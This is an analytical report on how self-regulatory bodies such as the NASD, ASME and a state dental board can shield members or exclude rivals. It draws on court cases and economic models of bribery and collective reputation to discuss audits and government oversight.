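# When self-regulatory bodies protect their own members, and how audits and government oversight can stop it

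## What self-regulatory bodies do and how they can protect their members

A self-regulatory body sets or enforces rules for an industry whose own firms fund or govern it. Examples include bar associations that discipline lawyers, engineering societies that write safety codes and stock exchanges that police brokers. Its members are the firms and people who must follow the rules. The public relies on those rules but rarely sees anyone apply them. The government may have created the body, may supervise it, and may be able to take over its work. An external auditor can examine a firm and write a report, and belongs to neither the firm nor the body.

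### Who regulates, and why governments delegate

In a voluntary association, members agree to rules that nobody can legally force on them. American advertising works this way. The National Advertising Division, founded in 1971, investigates complaints about advertisements, and an advertiser who disagrees with its ruling can appeal to a board with members from inside and outside the trade. Pitofsky (1998), then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in his speech *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that the division had handled more than 3,500 cases, and that the advertiser dropped or changed the advertisement in a clear majority of them. When an advertiser refuses, the division often refers the matter to the FTC, which conducts its own investigation.

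Under supervised self-regulation, a government agency approves the body's rules and can review or overrule its decisions. FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, is supervised this way by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A government regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gets its powers from statute, and its leaders are political appointees. These labels can mislead, though, because a state agency can also be run by people the profession chose. In North Carolina, dentists elected most of the board of the state agency that regulated dentistry.

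Governments delegate regulation partly because an industry knows its own business and can often move faster than an agency. Pitofsky added that public budgets were unlikely to grow, and members' fees pay for work that taxpayers would otherwise fund. Some misconduct, such as cheating in a sporting contest, breaks no law, so only the sport's own body will punish it. Rule (1989), speaking as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in *Business Self-Regulation* that self-regulators have better incentives than officials because they gain or lose money depending on the results.

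That argument holds only where members bear the consequences of their failures. Rule himself said that safety standards matter most where customers cannot judge quality and the supplier may escape liability for the harm. Those are also the cases where a firm loses least by neglecting safety.

Self-regulatory bodies get both their expertise and their money from the firms they regulate, which creates a conflict of interest. *New Statutory Self-Regulatory Organization* (Seligman, 2005) quotes the SEC on the problem of an organisation that "both serves the commercial interests of and regulates its members or users". The SEC's 2004 *Concept Release*, which sought comments on the whole system of self-regulation in the securities industry, added that competition between markets for listings and trading was straining enforcement and its funding. According to *Self-Regulation Revisited*, a summary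 of the release by the law firm WilmerHale, the SEC also feared that mergers were leaving these bodies dependent on fewer members for most of their money, and that they might hesitate to discipline those members.

### What counts as capture

Capture happens when an overseer is steered towards the interests of those it oversees and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of the idea in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, where he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

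Stigler argued that an industry would rather have the state restrict entry than give it cash, because cash would attract new firms that would claim a share of it. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek control over entry. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, which had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little and has no reason to study the matter, while the industry gains a great deal and will work to unseat a politician who refuses its demands.

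Stigler's argument has held up better than his evidence. He tested it on eleven licensed occupations by checking whether states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he conceded that the results were "not robust". A reassessment on the website ProMarket fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

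Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should first give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. Finally, they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a rule profits an industry is not enough, since almost any rule profits somebody. Carpenter and Moss consider the airline board the closest thing to a proven case, but even there they find the evidence of the industry's own action and intent insufficient. They accept that their test will miss some real capture, but think it is far more common for people to see capture where there is none.

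They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the value of regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime. Finding some industry influence in a body therefore doesn't by itself justify abolishing it.

Carpenter and Moss wrote their test with government agencies in mind, so it needs some adjusting for a self-regulatory body. When members sit on the board, it is easy to prove that the industry acted, but hard to prove harm to the public and the intent behind it. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. A voluntary body may have no statute behind it, in which case its own published rules are probably the best available standard, because they record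 what it promised the public it would enforce.

### Shielding members and keeping out newcomers

A self-regulatory body can protect its members in two ways. It can shield them, which means failing to look for, disclose or punish their wrongdoing in order to protect them. It can also write and interpret rules to keep newcomers from competing with incumbents, the firms already established in the industry. Carpenter and Moss draw a similar line between "corrosive" capture, which weakens rules and enforcement, and the entry-barrier capture that worried Stigler.

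Shielding members is much harder to detect than excluding newcomers. Lax enforcement can result from a small staff, poor evidence or a wish to protect someone, and the customers it harms may never learn of it. A newcomer shut out of a market knows at once and can sue, which is one reason exclusion appears so often in court records.

However, exclusion can be legitimate. As Rule observed, keeping out unsafe products and incompetent practitioners is often the whole purpose of self-regulation. Whether an exclusion is abusive depends on who makes the decision and on what grounds. Two U.S. Supreme Court cases show how seriously this power can be abused.

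The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a safety code for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with over 90,000 members, relied heavily on volunteers from industry and government. Its codes were only advisory, but 46 states had adopted the boiler code, which required a device to cut off the fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a newer firm, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a design that included a short time delay. The delay kept the device from cutting off the fuel needlessly when water in the boiler surged and bubbled.

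John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive of an insurance company whose controlling owner acquired McDonnell & Miller within the year. The two men helped draft a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it in. ASME's staff routinely passed it to Hardin, who avoided putting his reply to the full subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial". An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and it went out on ASME stationery. It warned that a delay gave no positive assurance of a safe water level. That did not follow, because a device mounted high enough leaves room for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that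 Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not forbid time delays, but also confirmed the intent of its first letter. Customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets for salvage value, except its lawsuit.

The case also includes rare written evidence of intent that would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. In 1973, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because he was good at getting code-writing committees to "legislate" for the company's products, and called this a planned strategy.

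After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and decided that all the society's officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the original letter, and his role came out only the next year, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. The court record does not show whether the committee was protecting colleagues or simply did a poor job.

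ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved what its officials did, or if they had meant to benefit the society. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and held it liable for anything they did with the apparent authority of their positions. The majority reasoned that if liability required approval, a society could escape it by avoiding learning what its officials were doing. Justice Powell, writing for the three dissenters, thought the broader liability unfair to a nonprofit that received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and feared that ASME would stop answering them. ASME had responded to the lawsuit by publishing its written interpretations, and reviewing them revealed some technical errors. This is decent evidence for the majority's view that liability makes a body examine its own conduct more closely.

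The dental board in the U.S. Supreme Court case *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) got its authority from state law. Dentists elected six of its eight members, all of them practising dentists. Hygienists elected the seventh, and the governor appointed the eighth to represent consumers. When people who were not dentists began to offer cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. A dentist ran the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. Most of the board's members in those years also earned money from whitening teeth.

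Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering these competitors to stop, often with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls, suggesting that they consider expelling the whitening kiosks. The state's dental law did not mention whitening. The board never made a formal rule about whitening, which an independent state commission would have reviewed. The competitors left the market because of the letters.

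The board claimed the immunity from federal antitrust law that states have for their own policies. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by people active in the trade has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it; having the power to supervise without using it is not enough. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, must have the power to veto or change it, and may not be active in the market.

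Justice Alito argued in dissent that a state agency remains one whoever sits on it, and that practitioners are best able to regulate a technical profession. A dental board made up of accountants would favour dentists less, but it would also know less about dentistry. He also asked what a "controlling number" of insiders meant, and whether it included a minority that could block decisions. Anyone drafting a charter for such a body still has to answer these questions.

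The majority looked at the board's structure and at the risk that members would confuse their own interests with the state's. It did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. This standard is easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's, and it is more useful for someone designing a board, because nobody can prove the members' intent before the board has met.

### How far antitrust law reaches

American courts generally judge self-regulation by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. Pitofsky, speaking for himself and not the FTC, saw virtually no legal risk when an association announces guidelines and refers breaches to a government agency. He thought it could also publish the names of members who fall short, if its process is fair. Binding penalties attract closer scrutiny, but he saw no reason for associations to give them up. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for failing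 to punish anyone, at least in the United States.

The same law offers little help against shielding. Rule described its concern as conduct that restricts output and raises prices, and a body that quietly lets a guilty member off need do neither. Other checks have to do that work. Someone judging or designing a self-regulatory body can look for them by asking these questions in turn:

1. Does the body gain or lose when it punishes a guilty member, and does the answer change when many members are guilty?
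2. If it were shielding someone, what would the signs be, and who outside the body could bring the facts to light?
3. How much does one member's misconduct cost the others, and can the body do anything to a member that the member would fear?
4. Does the government have a reserve power, meaning a legal power to step in and enforce when the body does not? Do members believe that it would use it?
5. Who chooses and pays the external auditor, and who checks the auditor's work?
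6. How do the oversight bodies on offer for AI developers in 2026 fare on each of these points?

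## Working out whether a body gains by punishing its members

A self-regulatory body that punishes a guilty member may win credit with the public, but it may also lose the member's dues, annoy the other members and alarm customers who had suspected nothing. Javier Núñez (also published as Núñez Errázuriz), an economist at the University of Chile, built a series of purely theoretical models to weigh these gains and losses. Data on the question would be hard to interpret because, as he explains in *La autorregulación como concepto regulatorio*, a body that exposes no fraud may have none to expose or may not be looking, and one that exposes a great deal may be diligent or may have let fraud spread.

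### How a guilty member buys silence

Núñez, Díaz and Vargas (2003), in *Autorregulación con la posibilidad de corrupción*, set up a game with three players: a self-regulatory body, one of its members, and the customers. The member sells something whose quality customers cannot judge even after using it, such as medical treatment or a car repair. It profits by cutting quality, which the authors call fraud. The game runs in this order:

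1. Chance decides whether searching for fraud is cheap or expensive for this body. The body and the member learn the answer, but customers don't.
2. The body chooses how hard to search, and the member chooses how much fraud to commit.
3. The body may find the fraud. Its chance of doing so rises with its effort and with the amount of fraud there is to find.
4. If it finds fraud, the body either exposes the member, who then suffers a fixed penalty, or takes a payment and keeps quiet.
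5. Customers see an exposure or see nothing. They revise their opinion of the body, and its reputation gains or loses value accordingly.

The two sides cannot bargain over the size of the penalty, because the law or the body's statutes set it in advance. It might be a fine, suspension, expulsion or a prison sentence. For a prison sentence, the body only has to report the member to the authorities. The paper assumes that the body cannot let the member off once a case is public, so any deal has to include keeping the case secret.

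Suppose exposing the member would be worth 2 to the body in reputation, and the penalty would cost the member 10. The body will keep quiet for any payment above 2, and the member will pay up to 10. They have 8 to share, and if they split it evenly, the member pays 6. The body exposes the member only if the reputation it gains is worth at least as much as the penalty costs.

A harsher penalty therefore makes it easier for a member to bribe the body to stay silent. If the government raises the penalty from 10 to 50 and exposing the member is still worth only 2 to the body, the member can offer a bribe five times as large. Cutting the penalty below 2 would end the bribery, but it would deter few people. Núñez and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave the right level of penalty to later research.

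The bargain can also fail because the member is short of money. A member who can raise only 1 is exposed, while one who can raise 3 buys silence cheaply. A body's record of punishing small firms is therefore weak evidence of its honesty, since a corrupt body would have the same record. The two sides could also give up the deal if hiding it costs more than the 8 they have to share. The paper leaves out such costs and acknowledges that including them would reduce the corruption it predicts. This is a reason to design bodies with records that are hard to falsify, such as a public log of every complaint.

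In an industry body, the "bribe" need not be cash. A large member can reward the body's officials by continuing to pay dues when it might have left, voting for them, or hiring them later. The SEC was worried about this kind of bribe when it feared that mergers would leave securities self-regulators dependent on a few large firms. Dues can also help hold a corrupt deal together. Courts won't enforce such a deal, so the authors assume that both sides keep their word. They also mention other reasons it might hold, including benefits that arrive over time and stop if either side cheats, a description that fits annual dues well.

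### When an exposure improves the body's reputation

The figure of 2 for the value of exposure depends on what customers conclude when the body exposes a fraud. Suppose customers think the body is equally likely to be diligent or lax, and they draw no conclusion when it exposes nothing. Suppose also that being thought certainly diligent is worth 12 more to the body than being thought certainly lax. If diligent bodies find fraud 40% of the time and lax ones 20%, an exposure raises customers' estimate of the chance that the body is diligent from one half to two thirds. That increase of one sixth is worth a sixth of 12, or 2, to the body.

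However, diligence also deters fraud. If it deters so much that diligent bodies find fraud 20% of the time and lax ones 40%, the same exposure lowers the estimated chance that the body is diligent to one third. The body then loses 2 by telling the truth, and will keep quiet without being paid to. Núñez and colleagues associate this case with low levels of searching, because the first inspections deter the most fraud. People may therefore blame a body that has long been lax for the first frauds it exposes, when it deserves credit for exposing them.

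When a body exposes a cheat, customers also draw conclusions about the other members. They trust the rest less if they think the members are alike, and don't change their view of the rest if they think the members are unrelated. Núñez Errázuriz shows that the body gains from removing what officials like to call one bad apple only if customers then think the others *less* likely to cheat, and he finds it hard to think of a reason why they would.

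A self-regulatory body can fail to search for misconduct even when nobody can bribe it to stay silent. If customers expect it not to search, it gains nothing by exposing members, so it doesn't search, and the customers turn out to be right. This outcome is always possible in the model.

### Whether a bribed body is better than none

The possibility of bribes can either increase or reduce fraud. The member has less to fear from being caught, because the bribe costs less than the penalty, but the body has a new reason to search, because it can collect a bribe when it finds fraud. Which effect is larger depends partly on who bargains better. If the member can hold the payment down to about 2, the body has little reason to search and the member has little to fear, so there is more fraud than under a body that could not take bribes.

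A body that sells its silence about members' fraud can still be better than no body at all, which in Carpenter and Moss's terms is weak capture. The body has to find fraud before it can sell its silence. If the body and the member choose at the same time, the body does search, and the member commits less fraud than it would if nobody were looking, because it expects to pay when caught.

An important exception can arise when the body fixes its search effort first, for example by setting an annual inspection budget, and the member then decides how much to cheat. If searching deters a lot of fraud, the body can foresee that more inspections will mean less fraud to find and fewer bribes to collect. It then searches as little as possible, and fraud reaches its maximum. Núñez and colleagues calculate that the body earns more this way, so it would like to commit itself to minimal searching. They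 admit that this would be hard to confirm in practice, but a reader can at least find out who sets the inspection budget.

The more hopeful result also depends on the member paying for each discovery. A member that keeps paying dues in return for general leniency pays the same whether or not the body finds anything, so the body has no reason to look. The authors mention bribes agreed before any discovery but did not model them, and they expect such bribes to accompany low vigilance. This case seems more realistic for most trade associations, and a captured body may then do no better than having no body at all.

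### Five obstacles when the game repeats

*A repeated game of self regulation* (Núñez Errázuriz, 2000) examines whether dealing with the public for years gives a body a reason to behave well. Customers in the model see neither fraud nor the body's search for it. They trust the body until a fraud becomes public, then take their business elsewhere, permanently in the simpler version of the model and temporarily in the fuller one. Voluntarily exposing a fraud can only drive customers away, so the body never does it, and customers learn of a fraud only if it leaks.

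The threat of a leak can still make the body search, since less fraud means less to leak. Let D be the extra income per year that customers' trust brings, and γ the chance that a fraud the body has found leaks out. Let δ be the weight the body gives to next year's income relative to this year's. Let p₁ be its yearly chance of finding fraud when it searches little, and p₂ its chance when it searches hard. The body will search hard only if the extra yearly cost is less than

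D × γδ(p₁ − p₂) / (1 − δ(1 − γp₁)).

For illustration, put D at 10, δ at 0.9, p₁ at 0.5 and p₂ at 0.2. The most the body will spend per year on searching hard is then:

| What customers can learn | Most the body will spend |
|---|---|
| 1% of discoveries leak | 0.26 |
| 10% leak | 1.9 |
| 50% leak | 4.2 |
| Every discovery leaks | 4.9 |
| Customers see the searching itself | 9 |

Núñez Errázuriz draws out five obstacles to a body that does its job:

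1. It must care enough about future income.
2. Searching must cost much less than the income that trust brings in.
3. Evidence of fraud must have a good chance of getting out against the body's will.
4. Harder searching must make it clearly less likely that fraud comes to light. It may do the opposite, because a body that searches harder also finds more of the fraud that remains.
5. Even if all of this holds, customers may expect nothing of the body, in which case it has no trust to protect and does nothing.

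In the bribery model, the body gained from exposures only if searching harder led to more discoveries overall. The fourth obstacle involves the opposite condition, since the body searches only if searching harder leads to fewer discoveries, and no industry can meet both conditions at once. The public can reasonably reward a body for publishing cases when inspections mainly uncover fraud. But when inspections mainly prevent fraud, the body has a reason to search and also a reason to hide whatever it finds.

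In the repeated game, a body would be better off if it could commit itself to openness, because customers would then believe it when it reported no fraud. Núñez Errázuriz suggests an open-book policy or access for a public agency, though he is unsure whether customers would believe in it. He also compares two kinds of public check. An agency can read the body's files and interview its staff, which makes leaks more likely, or it can inspect members directly. If the body was doing nothing, direct inspection always reduces fraud, even if the body stays idle. If the body was already searching, direct inspection could in principle make it search less, while reading its files makes it search harder. Neither check makes the body volunteer what it knows, because it would rather risk the agency finding a case than disclose it.

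Núñez Errázuriz conjectures that inspections by an outside agency can give the body more reason to prevent fraud because the agency knows less than the industry, a gap that people often raise as an objection to outside inspection. If even a poorly informed inspector finds fraud, customers will conclude that there must be a lot of it. This assumes that customers reason carefully about how hard the fraud was to find.

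### Why many guilty members are harder to punish than one

So far there has been only one guilty member. As prevalence rises, punishment becomes less likely for several reasons.

A body that has found many cheats may expose some of them and cover up for the rest, because customers need somebody left to buy from. But customers can foresee this and suspect the members who were never named, so the body gains less from the cases it publishes.

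Guilty members may also end up judging one another. According to Bardhan's *Corruption and Development* (1997), Andvig and Moene's *How corruption may corrupt* (1990) assumes that a bribe-taking official who is caught can expect a lighter punishment when more officials are corrupt, because a corrupt superior costs less to deal with than an honest one. The same reasoning applies to a disciplinary panel of fellow members. If a body draws three panellists at random from a large membership, offenders hold a majority about 10% of the time when a fifth of members offend, and about 65% of the time when three fifths do. An offender who is not on the panel may still know something about those who are. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) notes that corrupt officials hesitate to denounce each other because the accused can retaliate.

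The prospect of losing dues adds to this incentive. If twenty members pay equal dues, expelling one costs the body 5% of its income and expelling twelve costs it 60%. The twelve could also credibly threaten to leave together and form their own body, which a single offender could not, though this threat is weaker where the law requires membership.

Finally, investigators may not have time to pursue every case. Tirole cites a theory of crime by the economist Raaj Sah in which the investigation budget barely grows as crime does, so each additional offender lowers every offender's chance of getting caught. A staff that can complete five cases a year can deal with every offender if there are five, but only a tenth of them if there are fifty. This can happen in an honest body, and an outsider looking only at the punishment rate could mistake it for shielding.

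### A worked example of the tipping point

These numbers are invented to show how the pressures combine. Let w be prevalence, the share of members who break the rules. Suppose the body punishes an offender with probability 0.5(1 − w), so the chance is one half when almost nobody offends and zero when everybody does. The penalty is 10, and an offender gains 2 from each offence.

The expected penalty is 10 × 0.5(1 − w), or 5(1 − w). A member gains by offending when 2 is more than 5(1 − w), which happens when w exceeds 0.6. The last column of the table adds an outside check that works independently of the body, catches 25% of offenders whatever the prevalence, and leads to the same penalty of 10.

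| Share of members offending | Chance that the body punishes an offender | Net gain from offending | Net gain with the outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −3 | −4.25 |
| 0.3 | 35% | −1.5 | −3.1 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 10% | +1 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0% | +2 | −0.5 |

Without the outside check, the industry can settle in either of two states. If fewer than 60% of members offend, offending loses money, members give it up, and prevalence falls towards zero. If more than 60% offend, the honest members see that they are losing out, and prevalence rises towards one. Two industries with the same rules and penalties and equally decent people can therefore end up at opposite extremes because one started below 60% and the other above it. Bardhan makes the same point about countries with a diagram that has two stable levels of corruption and an unstable one between them.

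Suppose the outside check catches offenders with probability q. When everybody offends, the body punishes nobody, so the expected penalty is 10q. If q is above 0.2, this penalty exceeds the gain of 2 and the high state disappears. If q is only 0.1, the high state survives, but the tipping point rises from 0.6 to about 0.78.

Tougher penalties alone cannot get rid of the bad state. Doubling the penalty to 20 moves the tipping point to 0.8, but once everybody offends, the chance of punishment is still zero, so no penalty, however large, deters anyone. Giving the body more inspectors has the same limit if its chance of punishing anyone still falls to zero. Only a check that keeps working when most members are guilty can get rid of the bad state.

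The outsider's report must also lead to a real penalty. If the offender loses only 4 from it, for example because customers leave, q has to exceed 0.5. An auditor whom the members choose and pay may become more lenient as prevalence rises. If so, q falls as w rises and the argument fails.

### Why a bad state can last after a crackdown

In this example, a crackdown works if it lasts long enough to push prevalence below 0.6. If it only lowers prevalence from 1 to 0.7, it fails as soon as it ends. Results may be worse than this because, Tirole argues, customers remember members' past behavior.

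Collective reputation is the public's opinion of a whole group. Customers know only part of each member's record, so they judge a member partly by what the group has done. If the group has a good reputation, a member with a clean record gets the best business and so has a reason to keep the record clean. Members of a group with a bad reputation gain nothing from a clean record, so those who might have stayed honest cheat.

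His equations can be applied to a hypothetical industry in which 30% of firms never cheat, 10% always do, and 60% decide by weighing the costs. Each year a tenth of the firms leave and new ones replace them. Customers have a 30% chance of learning that a firm has cheated in the past, and they give their best business only to firms they think are at least 80% likely to be honest. In normal times, a firm with no known offence is 92% likely to be honest, so it gets that business.

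Suppose that in one exceptional year all the firms that weigh the consequences of cheating decide to cheat. In Tirole's model, a firm that has started cheating carries on because its record is already bad. A year later, a firm with no known offence is only 44% likely to be honest. Even if no newcomer cheats, that likelihood does not return to 80% until the thirteenth year.

A newcomer therefore faces at least twelve years of distrust whatever it does. Suppose cheating brings in an extra 2 a year, the best business is worth an extra 10 a year, and a firm values each year at 0.855 of the year before, to allow for interest and the chance that it will have left. Twelve years of cheating are then worth 11.7 today. The newcomer risks at most 3.2 of later income by cheating, so it cheats. The next year's newcomers make the same calculation, and trust never returns, even though each of these firms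 would have stayed honest in normal times.

In Tirole's model, a one-year campaign against corruption can stop the cheating for that year but change nothing afterwards. Tirole calls this an example and says he has no general proof that corruption rises more easily than it falls. The result also depends on customers being unable to tell newcomers from firms that took part in the scandal. A body could weaken that assumption by publishing each member's joining date and credible inspection results. In the model, the bad state cannot exist if customers know enough about individual records.

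He wrote mainly about officials and their clients, and his model doesn't include a self-regulatory body, so applying the model to one takes some inference. The closest part is his discussion of a firm whose customers never learn which worker made the product they bought. The workers maintain quality because the firm can dismiss them. A body that can see its members' conduct, and is able and willing to expel the bad ones, could protect a collective reputation in the same way.

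### Rivals and honest members

The tipping-point example treats all members as identical, but real members differ. If some would never offend, prevalence cannot rise above the share of those who might. With the numbers above, the high state disappears once more than 40% of members are incorruptible, because w cannot exceed 0.6. Someone judging a real industry should therefore ask how many of its firms have strong reasons of their own to follow the rules, such as exposure to lawsuits or a brand they sell in other markets.

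The example also assumes that members know how many others offend, but they may be wrong. Bardhan describes a study by Philip Oldenburg, who found very little bribery of the officials in charge of redrawing farm plots in villages in northern India. Many farmers believed otherwise, partly because middlemen took money from them, claimed to be passing it on, and kept it. An official whom everyone assumes to be corrupt may decide that he might as well take the money. In the same way, a false belief that 70% of an industry's members cheat could push the industry over the threshold when only 30% do, so reliable figures on how many members cheat are useful in themselves.

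Competition gives members a reason to expose each other's fraud, since the accuser may win the rival's customers. This probably works best when few firms offend and it is least needed, because an accuser then has little to fear. If most firms offend, the accuser is probably guilty of something too, and the rival can accuse it in return. Exposure by rivals therefore weakens as offending becomes more common, just as the body's own discipline does, so it cannot replace a check that stays equally strong. If customers judge the industry as a whole, the scandal hurts the accuser too. Rivals also have a reason to make false accusations. In the *Hydrolevel* case, a dominant firm used its place inside a standards body to discredit a newcomer's sound product.

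Núñez Errázuriz considers competition between bodies that serve the same industry, as in British financial services at the time. Each might look for fraud among the other's members to attract those members' customers, and might publish its own cases before somebody else did. Officials inside a single body might also compete for promotion by uncovering fraud. He leaves these possibilities for further study. Competing bodies could just as well attract members by promising to be lenient, and his argument doesn't rule that out.

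Honest members have the clearest interest in expelling cheats, who undercut them on cost and damage their shared reputation. But each honest member gets only part of the benefit of an expulsion, while whoever brings the complaint bears most of the trouble. Honest members may also prefer to expel cheats quietly, since a public case hurts them too. A quiet expulsion protects the remaining members but leaves the offender's customers unwarned. Honest members will therefore support discipline more readily than disclosure, so a charter that relies on them should require the body to publish its decisions.

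Honest firms' power depends on the voting rules. If firms that pay higher dues get more votes, and the largest payers are the offenders, honest firms can lose even when they are the majority. A firm's public support for oversight is poor evidence that it is honest. Núñez Errázuriz notes that dishonest firms also have a reason to support oversight, because opposing it would look like an admission.

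Some self-regulation also does not favour members. *Corporate law and self-regulation* (2015) studies Britain's Takeover Code and governance codes that require companies to comply or explain why they don't. It finds biases that are often inconsistent with the standard account that such rules favour the regulated, and argues that the governance codes give too much weight to holding managers accountable. This evidence is about how rules are written, and a body can write strict rules and then fail to enforce them. But it is a reason to work out what a particular body gains and loses by punishing its members before assuming that it will protect them.

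## Three bodies that shielded their members and what exposed them

Investigators eventually obtained tapes, letters or bank records on three self-regulatory bodies, which regulated American stock dealers, British newspapers and international athletics. Outsiders can therefore compare what the bodies' officials knew with what they told the public.

### Stock dealers and the missing eighths

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Each dealer, or market maker, posted a price at which it would buy a stock and a higher price at which it would sell. Small investors usually bought at the lowest selling price any dealer posted and sold at the highest buying price, so the gap between the two, called the inside spread, was a cost to them. Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the gap in a busy stock could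 in principle shrink to 12.5 cents.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never posted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8. If every dealer uses only even eighths, the spread between the best buying and selling prices can never fall below 25 cents. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which raised the question of whether dealers were tacitly colluding.

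The SEC later identified the convention behind the pattern. A dealer whose buying and selling prices were 75 cents or more apart was supposed to change them only in steps of 25 cents. Before May 1994, more than 80% of domestic stocks in Nasdaq's National Market fitted this convention. Dealers who broke it got harassing phone calls, and some other dealers refused to trade with them. Yet on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what the public paid, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks, which makes a simple preference for round numbers an unlikely explanation.

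The NASD had known the main facts for years. At a meeting of its Trading Committee in June 1990, with NASD staff present, one member described the convention as an "ethic", and two others said that narrowing a spread would bring phone calls. The committee decided to leave the matter to a New York traders' association, whose newsletter had called breaking the convention "clearly UNETHICAL" the year before. In June 1992 a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo to top management, and recommended protecting dealers who cut their prices. Nobody opened an investigation. When *Forbes* reported the phone calls in 1993, the same executive told colleagues that he believed the story.

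After newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings in May 1994, the NASD publicly denied them and paid for research to discredit them. Its contract with one outside economist let it block publication for $1,000. According to an internal memo, the NASD wanted this option because "poor results" might bring bad publicity.

The NASD's enforcement record was also lopsided. One basic rule required dealers to trade at the prices they posted. The NASD brought two formal cases against the larger firms under that rule in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994. In 1995, with the SEC investigating, it brought 13. Dealers also had to report trades within 90 seconds. In 1994, they reported at least 3.6% of trades late, about forty times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange. The NASD brought three cases against the larger firms for reporting failures that year.

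The NASD did, however, work hard to discipline firms that made heavy use of an automatic system for small orders, which the dealers hated because it forced them to trade at their posted prices. Its total number of cases could have made it look like a tough regulator. Committees of members decided whether to bring each case and then judged it, and NASD managers asked member firms to rate individual examiners.

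#### How the convention ended

Two professors exposed the arrangement using prices that anyone could have studied. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in several leading stocks, including Microsoft, switched to odd eighths almost in unison after the press reports, and that spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The publicity may not have been the only cause, because an NASD executive had urged dealers at a meeting two days before the first report to narrow their spreads. The rest of the market changed more slowly. It took government investigators with subpoenas to obtain thousands of hours of traders' recorded phone calls.

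The Justice Department (1996) charged 24 firms with fixing investors' costs and settled the case the same day. It had no legal power to seek money. The firms instead agreed to record at least 3.5% of their traders' calls, up to 70 hours a week, to hand over recordings of any calls that broke the settlement, and to let government lawyers listen in unannounced. In a separate class action, investors won about $1 billion.

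Some economists still doubt that the dealers succeeded in raising spreads. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior academics, was sceptical that they could sustain collusion when more than 500 firms could start quoting any Nasdaq stock at two days' notice. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) found that when stocks moved to other exchanges, spreads fell much further in those that dealers had quoted in even eighths. *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* (Benston, 2007) repeated the test with more stocks and traced the difference to 21 thinly traded ones with very wide spreads. Barclay was a consultant to the investors who sued. The NASD had once hired Benston to review Christie and Schultz's work, but not to write this paper.

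The SEC's description of the market suggests how the pricing convention could survive among 500 competitors without a secret pact. Dealers usually kept their own customers' orders and matched the best price anyone posted. A dealer that posted a better price therefore won few extra orders and cut everyone's profit, including its own, so dealers had little reason to break the convention. The Justice Department found no sign of an express agreement among all the dealers. Regardless of how much investors lost, the NASD failed because it had evidence that its members were harassing price-cutters and did not investigate.

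The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 and acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. The NASD put regulation into a separate subsidiary, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board, and committed $100 million to surveillance and enforcement. Professional hearing officers began running disciplinary hearings, but industry representatives kept a majority on each hearing panel. Members' committees lost the power to veto cases.

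New SEC rules in 1997 made the better prices on private systems public. But Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, which suggests that they still feared retaliation after the reforms. In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

### The Press Complaints Commission and phone hacking

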